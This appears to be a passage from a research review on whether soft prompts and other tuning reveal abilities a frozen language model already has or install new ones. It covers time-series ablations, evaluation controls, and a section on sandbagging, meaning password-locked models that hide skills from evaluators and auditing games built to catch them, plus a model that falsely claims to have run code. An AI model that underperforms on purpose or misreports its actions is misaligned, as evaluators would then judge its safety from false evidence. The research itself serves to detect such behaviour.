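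The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that removing a language model no longer measures what language pretraining adds if the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning effort changes too. Tan and colleagues kept the other parts of each forecaster, but the single attention layer they substituted differs from GPT-2 in size and depth as well as in pretraining. Comparisons that favour language models can have the same weakness. *Using Pre-trained LLMs for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that a pretrained model forecast product demand better than simple networks with at least as many trained parameters. The number of trained parameters therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the architecture, rather than the pretraining, still could.

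### A faster start or a better forecast

Some of the researchers who replied in 2025 and 2026 asked whether pretraining helps a model learn forecasting, and the others asked whether it helps on data unlike the training series.

In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5 models of three sizes on time series, starting from either language weights or random ones. The models that started from random weights stopped improving while the others continued, so the gap did not close. This is evidence that pretraining helps, but not that a frozen model can forecast, because the researchers trained all the weights. Better language skills did not help. A version of T5 further trained to follow instructions did worse than random weights for the first six million tokens.

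Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, divided the range of possible values into 1,024 bins and gave each bin a token. In one condition, they froze all of Qwen3-0.6B except the token vectors and the output layer. This is nearly the reverse of prompt tuning, because it trains the vectors that represent the data and adds no prompt.

After 128 training steps, the frozen pretrained model's error on the next value was 59.6, compared with 111.6 for a frozen model with random weights. The error measure, CRPS, scores a whole range of predicted outcomes. On forecasts 64 steps ahead, the two models were equal at about 141. ARIMA, a standard statistical method, scored 11.9 on the next value, so both frozen models were still poor at this stage. By step 4,096, pretrained and random starts had reached similar errors in every condition, including the frozen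 one. In this experiment, pretraining sped up training but didn't improve the final forecasts. This conflicts with the lasting gap that Riachi and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and data, so neither is conclusive.

Roger and colleagues nevertheless argue that text pretraining gives a model structure that suits time series. They ran Wikipedia text through the frozen model and trained one linear map to turn its activations into curves that looked like real series. Among 1,920 passages, the closest matches covered 686 different series, compared with 54 when the model had random weights and 4 when the pretrained model was given random tokens.

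So the variety depends on both pretraining and meaningful text. But the match was loose. On new passages the average squared difference was 0.72, which for curves scaled this way means a correlation of about 0.64 with the best of 10,000 candidates. Resembling a real series is also much easier than predicting one. When Roger and colleagues used these curves to forecast the second half of a series from the first, the forecasts beat repeating the last value in only 37% of cases. Their average error was still 16% lower, because the forecasts that did better did so by a large margin.

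### Forecasting unfamiliar series

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, object that the earlier ablations mostly trained and tested on one small dataset at a time. They trained on 55 datasets together and kept seven others only for testing. Their frozen version resembles Time-LLM, with GPT-2 in place of LLaMA. They compared it to the same network with random weights and to a version without a language model. The table shows the average absolute error for some of the datasets (lower is better).

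| Dataset | In training? | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen random weights | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electrical equipment) | Yes | 0.445 | 0.460 | 0.432 |
| Electricity | Yes | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.255 |
| Exchange rates | Yes | 0.389 | 0.423 | 0.407 |
| NASDAQ | No | 0.635 | 0.936 | 0.922 |
| Solar | No | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.349 |
| ZafNoo | No | 0.458 | 0.447 | 0.430 |

By this measure, frozen GPT-2 was the best of the three on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. The benefit was largest where the statistics of a series change over time, as in the NASDAQ data. This is the strongest evidence that a frozen language model can improve forecasts, and it is compatible with Tan and colleagues' results on familiar data.

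The comparison also shows that random weights alone are an inadequate baseline. The frozen random network did worse than no network in every case. On ETTh1, electricity and two other datasets, pretraining looks helpful next to random weights, although the best forecasts came from removing the model. A random network inside a forecaster can scramble information that the trained parts would otherwise use, so pretraining can look helpful just because it avoids this damage.

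In the image experiments, the random network did not appear to hurt performance, possibly because Lu and colleagues also trained the normalisation parameters in every layer, which partly adapts the network. When Qiu and colleagues trained all the weights instead, models with random starts regained much of the lost performance. On NASDAQ, the random start reached 0.672, close to the 0.640 from pretrained weights.

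They then added a switch that learned whether to send each piece of a series through GPT-2 or around it. On the new datasets, it sent 65% to 84% of the pieces through the pretrained model but only 14% to 26% through the one with random weights. This supports the view that the pretrained weights were useful. On ZafNoo, however, the switch sent 78% through GPT-2 even though the version without GPT-2 had forecast better.

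Qiu and colleagues gave the model written background on each dataset and statistics about the recent values. Leaving this text out made the forecasts noticeably worse, especially on new datasets. Only a pretrained model can understand such text, so its advantage over a randomly initialized one may partly come from ordinary reading. Other forecasting models seem to make less use of their text. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025), replacing the whole prompt with random text usually changed the error only slightly, for example from 0.377 to 0.384 on the shortest ETTh1 forecasts.

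*LLMODE* (2026), a study of forecasting across regions, likewise found that a frozen language model mattered most in places absent from the training data. It compared the 7-billion-weight language model with a simple network and a six-layer transformer that started from random weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

Even models pretrained on time series sometimes have only a small advantage over random weights, so a similarly small advantage for a language model does not mean that text was the wrong thing to learn from. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven time series models with randomly initialized copies on classification, and only one model individually had a statistically significant advantage. In *When, Not How Much* (2026), which tested predictions of rare events, pretrained features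 beat random ones in 26 of 30 comparisons, but random features were usually better for the model Timer. Architecture and a trained readout can evidently account for much of the performance on these tasks, whatever the model learned beforehand.

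## How a tuned prompt can mislead an evaluation

The image and time-series experiments were meant to measure how much pretraining adds to a score. People who evaluate a model before its release usually want to know the most it can do, because developers use the answer to decide whether it is safe to deploy. An ordinary prompt can lead evaluators to underestimate this. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model might also underperform strategically, which evaluators call sandbagging.

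Tuning can raise a model's score in ways that no one would think of writing in a prompt. But training a model's weights can also teach it new skills, so the score may overstate what the model could do before training. *Password-locked models*, a forum post by Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, suggests prompt tuning as one way to get a tighter estimate. This assumes that tuning a soft prompt teaches the model less than training its weights does, which is plausible for short prompts but not guaranteed.

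### False credit and false absence

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not itself provide the capability. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. An evaluator would notice a dictionary in a written prompt but could easily miss the equivalent in a soft prompt.

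A tuned prompt can lead to *false credit*, where the evaluator credits the model with an ability that the prompt supplied or a shortcut imitated. The opposite error is *false absence*, where the evaluator takes failed tuning as proof that the model lacks the ability.

The risk of each error depends on how often tuning succeeds with and without the ability. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have a skill. Let a be the chance that tuning raises the score if the model has the skill, and b the chance that it does so if the model lacks it. Bayes' rule then gives

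$$P(\text{skill}\mid\text{success})=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad P(\text{skill}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

The table uses invented values to show how the two rates matter.

| Tuning method | a | b | Chance of skill after success | Chance of skill after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, and rarely teaches | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| Reliable, but often teaches or finds shortcuts | 0.90 | 0.40 | 69% | 14% |
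| Unreliable, and rarely teaches | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |

Success with a tuned prompt is convincing evidence that the frozen model has an ability only if tuning would rarely succeed without that ability. Failure is convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability only if tuning would usually succeed when the ability is present. Longer training or a larger prompt will often make success more likely in both cases, so reducing the risk of missing a real ability tends to increase the risk of crediting the model with one it lacks.

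### Ten vectors before a benchmark

The German company Aleph Alpha has proposed prompt tuning as a routine step before scoring models on benchmarks. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) freeze the model, train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 of the benchmark's training questions, and then score the model on the test questions. For a model with 7 billion weights, the ten vectors equal about 0.0006% of the model's size, and training takes about a minute and a half, according to Erkan's blog post. They tested this on seven models and seven datasets.

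The proposal is mainly for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The blog post gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model has to put its final number after four hash signs. A base model correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells but did not write the answer in that form. It then repeated the question and answered 8. The model would get no credit on the benchmark. With a tuned prompt, the output ended with 16 in the required form.

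To check that the prompts taught only the format, Erkan and colleagues separately measured how often answers had the expected form, right or wrong (format-following accuracy), and how often they were correct in any form (knowledge accuracy). To measure knowledge accuracy on multiple-choice questions, they checked whether the model gave the right option the highest probability. For open questions, another model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. During tuning, format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat.

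On multiple-choice questions, a lack of improvement in knowledge accuracy is good evidence against false credit. If the prompt supplied answers or exploited a cue in the questions, the model would rank the right option first more often, so knowledge accuracy would rise.

The evidence is weaker for open questions, because an untuned model may give several answers and be marked correct if any of them is right, as the response with both 16 and 8 would be. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts and makes two independent attempts at each question. At least one will be right 64% of the time. If tuning makes it stop after one attempt and its knowledge accuracy stays at 64%, its success rate per attempt has risen from 40% to 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but the model could still have improved even if its measured accuracy didn't change.

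It is also hard to separate format from method. In the seashell example, the tuned output copied the benchmark's way of writing out each calculation. The base model had already worked in steps there, but on other problems, a prompt that encourages working in steps could improve the mathematics as well as the format.

Erkan argues that ten vectors and 80 steps are enough to learn a format but not new task knowledge. The prompt's size does not guarantee this, since ten vectors of 4,096 numbers could hold a French-English word list with several thousand entries. The stronger constraint is how much gradient descent can learn from 640 examples.

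Even a short training run can change more than the format of an answer. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained soft prompts to make a student model behave like a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. One mathematics prompt rose from 2% at its random starting values to 78% by update 40. The prompt also changed how the student worked, making it question or check a result more often before moving on. On the study's main measure, the soft prompt reached 86.8%, while written instructions in the same position reached at most 2.1%. The student may already have known how to check its work, so the prompt could still have selected an existing ability.

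Reading the prompt would not have revealed this. The same study found that, in soft prompts for six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closer to their starting word than to any other word, even though the vectors had moved far from it in five of the models.

Erkan and colleagues could strengthen their case by counting only a model's final answer. They could also tune a prompt on examples with the right format but wrong answers. If that prompt raised the benchmark score just as much, the correct answers in the training examples could not explain the gain.

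### When tuning fails

Petrov and colleagues suggest that prefix tuning can reveal which skills a model has. If prefix tuning fails on a task, they argue, the model probably lacks one of the necessary skills. The test worked well in their small transformers, where prefixes reliably brought out the pretrained tasks, so a was close to 1.

In larger models, *a* is often much lower. A frozen LLaMA2 classified emotions far better when Wang and colleagues moved the trained part outside the softmax than when they used an ordinary prefix. The new method may have taught the model something, but the prefix's failure was clearly weak evidence about what the frozen model could do.

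Nordby warns that a model may have an ability even if a soft prompt fails to elicit it. Besides unfinished training, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* gives two reasons for such a failure. The best training settings can vary with the task and the length of the prompt, and a task that needs a long prompt depends on the model attending accurately to all the prompt's vectors. The chess prompts' failure to reliably produce legal moves therefore does not prove that Pythia had no chess ability.

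Repeating the training with several settings and starting values would make a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, especially if the same procedure succeeded on a similar task the model was known to be able to do. However, every extra attempt is another chance to find a shortcut, so an evaluator who tries fifty combinations and reports the best score is less likely to miss an ability the model has but more likely to credit it with one it lacks.

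Nordby is more optimistic about models that conceal an ability, arguing that a model built by gradient descent cannot hide how it works from a soft prompt tuned by the same kind of optimisation. This may overstate what gradients can do. They show how a small change to the current prompt would affect the loss. If a model responds only to one exact password, small changes to an ordinary prompt may give no hint of the password. A soft prompt might unlock the skill in some other way, but this is not guaranteed.

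### Models with a known hidden skill

Researchers can measure how often tuning misses an ability by hiding one in a model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password doesn't help with the task, so a high score with it shows that the skill is in the weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the skill returned.

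In programming and mathematics, training on a single worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. A set of multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less of the skill, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could also recover much of the skill, but not if the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward.

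These models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of the locks by fine-tuning pretrained models. In a toy task, unlocking models trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as much data.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both errors in a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. A blue team tried to identify those two without knowing how any of the models had been trained. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the hidden performance on that task. But the same training raised some scores of models that had not been underperforming, by 10 percentage points in two cases. Even when it could train the models, the blue team classified only two of the five correctly.

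The size of an improvement could also be misleading. One underperforming model gained about 36 points on a set of computer security exercises, although the password raised its score by only 13. The extra gain may have come from new learning or from an ability that the password had not fully brought out. The tic-tac-toe scores more clearly overstated the models' ability. Training on one winning game took most models to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves from that game.

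Fine-tuning is not always so effective. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning recovered relatively little of the hidden performance in some password-locked models, with large differences between runs. Showing these models a few worked examples in the prompt recovered more, and training a small set of parameters in selected attention heads recovered most of it. An evaluator who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning could have greatly underestimated these models.

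The amount of tuning also matters. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained only a fraction p of the parameters in a LoRA and compared the result to training all of them:

$$R_p=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the parameters}}$$

The researchers looked for hidden tendencies rather than hidden skills. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but their ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. After training on examples of this behaviour with p at 5%, R was 0.64. R was 0 for two behaviours that the model was not known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The model learned none of the three behaviours when too few parameters were trained, and learned all three when every parameter was trained.

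This fits the trade-off between a and b, since too little tuning misses behaviours the model already has and too much teaches it new ones. But the right amount varied between behaviours. At 5%, one model trained to leave tasks unfinished in certain situations did not learn to do so more widely, even though it already had the tendency. A fixed recipe such as ten vectors and 80 steps may therefore work for some tasks but not others.

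The main experiments in all these studies trained weights or used written prompts, so they do not show how often a soft prompt would miss a hidden skill. Roger's post reasonably proposes that if evaluators want to use a gentler method such as prompt tuning to look for deliberately hidden abilities, it should at least be able to unlock password-locked models.

In the experiment closest to this question, Nordby tested whether a soft prompt could undo chat training in TinyLlama, a small open model. With 64 vectors, the chat version's loss on web text fell from 2.334 to 2.294. The same tuning also lowered the loss of the original model, which had no chat training to undo, from 2.310 to 2.285. About 0.025 of the chat version's 0.041 improvement may therefore reflect adjustment to the new text rather than recovery of a suppressed skill. The remaining 0.016 closed about two thirds of the original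 0.024 gap between the two models.

### Dangerous abilities, products and pretraining

When evaluators test a model for a dangerous ability, wrongly concluding that the model lacks it is usually the worse error, because developers might then release the model without adequate safeguards. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on the tested task to remove any underperformance, even though this can also raise the scores of honest models. This is sensible when good demonstrations exist, but there may be nobody who can write them for abilities beyond those of human experts.

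Falsely crediting a model with an ability could still lead developers to restrict a harmless model or guard against the wrong risk. If the evaluator's training examples supplied a dangerous procedure, the evaluator must already have had it, so the score is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone who did not.

Who can use the prompt also matters. Nordby points out that training a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights and a way to feed it vectors directly. If a company offers a model only through a text interface, an ability that appears only with trained vectors is a reason to search for text with the same effect, but it doesn't prove that such text exists. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable data can train the vectors, so the practical question is how much data, skill and money that takes.

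In a product comparison, false credit matters mainly when it favours some products over others. If tuning added five points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but in practice it affects some models more than others. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) improved the written prompt for each model before scoring it, and the rankings changed considerably. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when half the pairs of models have switched places. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tau was 0.80, so about one in ten pairs switched. The average tau was below 0.5, which means that more than a quarter of pairs switched on average.

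A buyer who plans to tune a model should compare tuned models. But for a buyer who will use ordinary prompts, a model that repeats the question and never stops is defective, even if it has the information needed to answer. Using a tuned prompt to remove that failure before scoring would overstate how well the model works for that buyer.

Tuning can also make a comparison between models fairer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that one model can beat another because it has had more practice with the type of test. Training every model on the task first reduces this advantage, but the result can depend heavily on the training examples. For instance, MMLU's training questions focus on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

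Aleph Alpha wants to use prompt tuning for a narrower purpose, to choose a base model to develop further. Erkan and colleagues report that scores with soft prompts predicted the ranking of the finished models better than scores with ordinary prompts. If this holds up, the method is useful for that purpose even if the prompts taught the models something. However, the baseline was weak. In the blog post, an untuned ranking is about 11 swaps of neighbouring models away from the final one, while a random order of seven models would be 10.5 away on average. Many of the untuned scores were close to zero, and the sorting often defaulted to alphabetical order.

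In a scientific claim about what pretraining taught, it matters both if pretraining gets credit for something the prompt supplied and if something the model learned is missed. Changing the pretraining itself can provide better evidence. Donoway and colleagues propose training a model on related tasks first and then measuring how much information it needs to learn the target task. In their framework, training on related tasks first can make the later learning look like elicitation instead of teaching and reduce the number of trained parameters required by more than a factor of ten. Such a drop would be direct evidence that the earlier training had supplied part of the ability.

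## Controls that separate the model's ability from the prompt's

Most evaluators can't afford to pretrain a new model to check one claim, but they can repeat the prompt tuning with one thing changed, such as the weights, the labels or the test questions. Each control rules out some explanations of a high score and leaves others open.

### Random weights

The random-weights control tests how much of a tuned prompt's score depends on pretraining. *Probing via Prompting* applied this control to five tasks about English grammar and meaning. It trained a prefix for each task on the smallest GPT-2, then repeated the training on a copy with random weights. For comparison, it also trained a small separate network to do each task from the random copy's activations.

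| Task | Prefix, trained GPT-2 | Prefix, random GPT-2 | Always the most common answer | Separate network, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.3% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 47.9% |
| Types of phrase | 86.7% | 36.0% | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Types of name | 93.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 35.9% |
| Who did what to whom | 85.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 53.1% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

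On the model with random weights, the prefix never scored more than 0.6 points above always giving the most common answer. Nearly all of the pretrained model's gain over that baseline therefore depended on pretraining, although on the last task the gain was only 12 points.

The last column shows a weakness of the control, which is that a low score on random weights may only mean that the untrained model is hard to steer. The separate network reached 47.9% on parts of speech, so the random model's activations still contained useful information, presumably about which word was at each position, but the prefix did not use it. Similarly, Hsu and Lai proved that good prompts exist for a fully random transformer, but gradient descent did not find them.

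Pretraining can also make a model harder to steer, because the prompt has to overcome behavior learned in pretraining, such as always predicting the next token. The gap between the two scores is therefore not an exact measure of what pretraining contributed.

Each copy also needs its own learning rate. Rothermel and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen models on nested operations, and the ranking of the models was different at every rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

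### Recalling facts or learning them

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) tests whether a model's correct answers with tuned prompts come from facts it learned in pretraining or from patterns in the tuning data. The paper uses LAMA, a test with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth. The language model BERT fills the gap in sentences like "Dante was born in ___". BERT was right 31.1% of the time with hand-written sentences and 48.6% with vectors trained on 800 other facts per relation.

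The extra correct answers may not all come from BERT, even though none of the tuning facts were in the test. A simple classifier that counted words in the tuning facts scored 24.6% without any language model. It learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. On a slightly smaller version of the test, tuned vectors scored 50.8% with the trained BERT. With a BERT that had random weights, they scored 19.9%, mostly by producing the most common answer.

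Zhong and colleagues called a fact easy if the word-counting classifier or a randomly initialized BERT could predict it after training on the tuning data, and hard if neither could. They did not subtract one score from the other because that would undercount the facts stored in BERT, which may include some that can also be guessed.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentence | 41.5% | 24.3% |
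| Words chosen by AutoPrompt, an automatic search | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Trained vectors | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The trained vectors gained 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is much better evidence of recall, though the tuning data may contain patterns that the classifiers missed. The vectors also caused new mistakes. With them, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, the right answer for 72% of the questions about continents.

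AutoPrompt exposed a more serious problem with the control. Pretraining had made it easier for a prompt to install a guess, so testing on the random BERT could miss what a prompt learned from the tuning data. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random BERT, but on the trained BERT its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. One prompt made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person held.

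Randomising only part of the model can reveal such learning. On the relation "member of", tuned vectors scored 2.2% when all of BERT's weights were random, but 45.8% when only its embeddings were random. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still described it as unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

### Arbitrary labels

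In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control that changes the labels instead of the weights. Each word has the same randomly chosen part of speech wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a high score has to come from memorising. They define *selectivity* as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

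A linear classifier using activations from ELMo, an older language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network using the same activations scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear classifier but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's score on real parts of speech is weaker evidence of what ELMo had learned.

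In *Probing via Prompting*, a prefix on the trained GPT-2 scored 74.5% on a control task with randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. Its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, was 19.8 points, the lowest of the three methods tested. On a GPT-2 with random weights, a prefix scored 7.7% on the same control task.

The two controls seem to conflict, since the prefix learned almost nothing on random weights but memorised most of a meaningless word list on trained ones. The likely reason is that the trained GPT-2 gives each word a distinct activation that the prefix can attach a label to. Installing a shortcut can therefore depend on pretraining too, so a score that collapses on random weights does not prove that the prefix selected an existing ability.

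A high control score shows that a prompt could have memorised its training data, but not that it did so on the real task. Testing on words absent from the tuning data helps, because their random labels can't be predicted.

Arbitrary labels can also test whether a classifier relies on one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict which of a model's activations will produce a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting position alone. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

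The same method would work for SNLI, the inference test in which negations often signal a contradiction. Researchers could shuffle the labels among the pairs that contain a negation and, separately, among the pairs that do not. Negations would still predict contradictions as well as before, but nothing else would predict the labels. Training a soft prompt on these labels would show how high a score is possible from the cue alone.

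### Counting bits

Five vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can store

$$5\times 4{,}096\times 16=327{,}680\ \text{bits}$$

The prompt's small size does not by itself rule out memorising. A thousand yes-or-no labels hold at most 1,000 bits, and the prompt has room for more than 300 times that. In practice, the model would also have to match each question to its stored answer, and attention limits how much it can retrieve from a prompt.

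*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found no significant correlation between a soft prompt's length and its final score on three tasks. If prompts worked by storing answers, longer ones should usually score higher.

The amount of information that training actually uses is more revealing than the amount a prompt can hold. Donoway and colleagues measure it for fine-tuning with *excess description length*:

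$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their losses fall from 1 bit, the level of guessing, to 0.2 bits. The first model's loss falls all at once after ten examples, so its EDL is 10 + 198 − 200 = 8 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily and averages 0.6 bits, so its EDL is 600 − 200 = 400 bits. With random labels, the loss on new questions would stay at 1 bit and the EDL would be about zero.

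The first model probably needed to learn only which of its existing skills to use, while the second had more to learn. The formula requires only losses, so researchers could also apply it to a soft prompt. But Donoway and colleagues stress that the result depends on the training method. Soft prompts often train slowly, which would inflate the count.

Pretraining can still matter when the bit count is large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits, or some 600 kilobytes, to get the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score on school mathematics. No program came close to that score with random weights. After Olmo's developers trained the model further, using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This training included the test's own training questions, which may explain part of the change.

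### Tuning on a few examples

A simpler way to limit the information is to tune on very few examples. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example was often enough to bring out much of an ability the model already had. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to explain how this can work. The responses "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct, and one example shows which kind the task requires.

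Incomplete existing knowledge also speeds up learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on pairs of medical terms and their identifiers. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the model already had some knowledge of a pair that it could not reliably produce.

Failure with few examples is harder to interpret. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 worked solutions substantially improved the reasoning of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, but not that of the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. The smaller models may have lacked the ability, or it may have been harder to bring out in them.

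Learning a task from a handful of examples is evidence that prompt tuning did not install a complicated solution, but it does not rule out a shortcut. A model could pick up a simple rule such as "negation means contradiction" from that few examples.

### Longer and shifted inputs

Inputs unlike those used in tuning can expose a solution that fits only the training data. For example, the soft prompts that Genewein and colleagues trained for untrained transformers quickly got worse on inputs longer than those used in tuning. Models can also fail on long inputs for other reasons, so researchers should check whether the same frozen model declines as much with a written prompt. A soft prompt that works on unfamiliar inputs may still have installed a rule, such as the formula for converting to Celsius.

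Removing one cue may leave another in place. One version of LAMA leaves out facts that a model could guess from a name, such as the birthplace of someone with an Italian-sounding name. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the trained vectors' lead over hand-written sentences hardly changed, at 17.5 points on the full test and 16.6 on this version. The vectors could still rely on which answers are common, because always giving the most common answer scored 22.0% on the full test and 23.8% on the reduced one.

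### Comparison with a text prompt

If a short written instruction scores as high as a soft prompt, the soft prompt's vectors probably supplied no special solution. This comparison requires that the instruction not contain the solution and that its wording not be fitted to the test data. Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Inserting the word "a" into one of LAMA's hand-written sentences raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the correct share was 27.3%.

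*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* has the model describe its own soft prompt, then gives the description to the frozen model without the vectors. It repeats this with descriptions written without access to the soft prompt. The difference between the two scores shows what the soft prompt contributed to the description beyond the model's own skill at writing instructions. Every soft-prompt vector starts as the embedding of a space character, so the starting values do not supply words that describe the task.

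A soft prompt may draw on an ability the model already has even if no written prompt can reproduce its effect. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* analyses a soft prompt for mathematics that made a model check its intermediate results, an effect that written instructions barely reproduced. 80% of the improvement remained when only the answer tokens could attend to the soft prompt, compared with 33% when only the question tokens could. The soft prompt evidently worked mainly by influencing the model as it wrote, and a skill like checking may be hard to maintain through a written instruction.

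For tasks with long answers, researchers can also sample many responses to a written prompt. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes accessible behaviour more likely from training that extends what a model can reach. For example, if a few of 100 sampled programs work, the ability was probably accessible before tuning. This test doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets half of them right.

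### Checks on a failed prompt

Comparing a soft prompt with LoRA helps to explain why a prompt failed. The comparison is fairest when both have the same number of trained values. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers match a LoRA of width 1 on four matrices of 4,096 by 1,024:

$$4\times(4{,}096+1{,}024)=20{,}480$$

If LoRA succeeds where the prompt fails, as in Petrov and colleagues' counting experiment, then the prompt did not fail because it had too little data or too few trained parameters. LoRA's success does not show that the model already had the ability, since LoRA can teach a new ability as well as elicit an existing one.

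Password-locked models provide another check on a tuning recipe, because the evaluator knows the ability is there. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to compare elicitation methods.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a frozen model can work out daily totals without writing down any steps. A typical question is "A machine in Leeds uses 400 litres of water every 6 hours. Does it use more than 1,200 litres a day?" The machine uses 1,600 litres a day, so the answer is yes. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions. The model scores 60% with a written instruction and 88% with five vectors tuned on 1,000 questions. These numbers and those below are invented.

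| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt on an untrained copy, with its own learning rate | 51% |
| Soft prompt trained on a random answer for each of 250 towns, tested on new questions about those towns | 57% |
| Soft prompt trained on 16 examples | 83% |
| LoRA with 20,480 trained values | 89% |
| Balanced questions, soft prompt | 62% |
| Balanced questions, LoRA | 63% |
| Balanced questions, written instruction | 59% |

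The first three results seem to favour selection. The score depends on pretraining, and the prompt is poor at memorising arbitrary answers for towns. The prompt could hold 327,680 bits, but 16 labels supply at most 16 bits, which is very little for teaching a method of calculation. LoRA does about as well as the soft prompt, so there is no sign that the prompt's position at the input limits performance.

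The evaluator then notices that intervals of 4 hours or less usually go with the answer yes. Judging by the interval alone gives the right answer to 86% of the original questions. She writes 1,000 balanced questions on which this rule is right only half the time. The soft prompt's lead over the written instruction falls from 28 points to 3, a gap that could easily be chance. With the soft prompt, the model is right on 98% of the balanced questions where the rule works but only 26% of those where it fails, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model scores 85% on the original questions when a written instruction tells it to judge by the interval alone, so it can follow the rule without trained vectors.

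This prompt installed a shortcut. LoRA's score fell as much as the soft prompt's, so the problem comes from the tuning data rather than the soft prompt. The model may still be able to do the calculation, so concluding that it lacks the ability could be wrong.

The evaluator then tunes a new prompt on 1,000 balanced questions. With it, the model scores 81% on new balanced questions and 80% when the amounts are ten times larger. Tuning on only 16 balanced examples gives 76%, while an untrained copy of the model stays at 50%. Selection is the best explanation for the second prompt's results. Installation would have been more likely if the score had stayed near 59% with 16 examples and risen only after several thousand.
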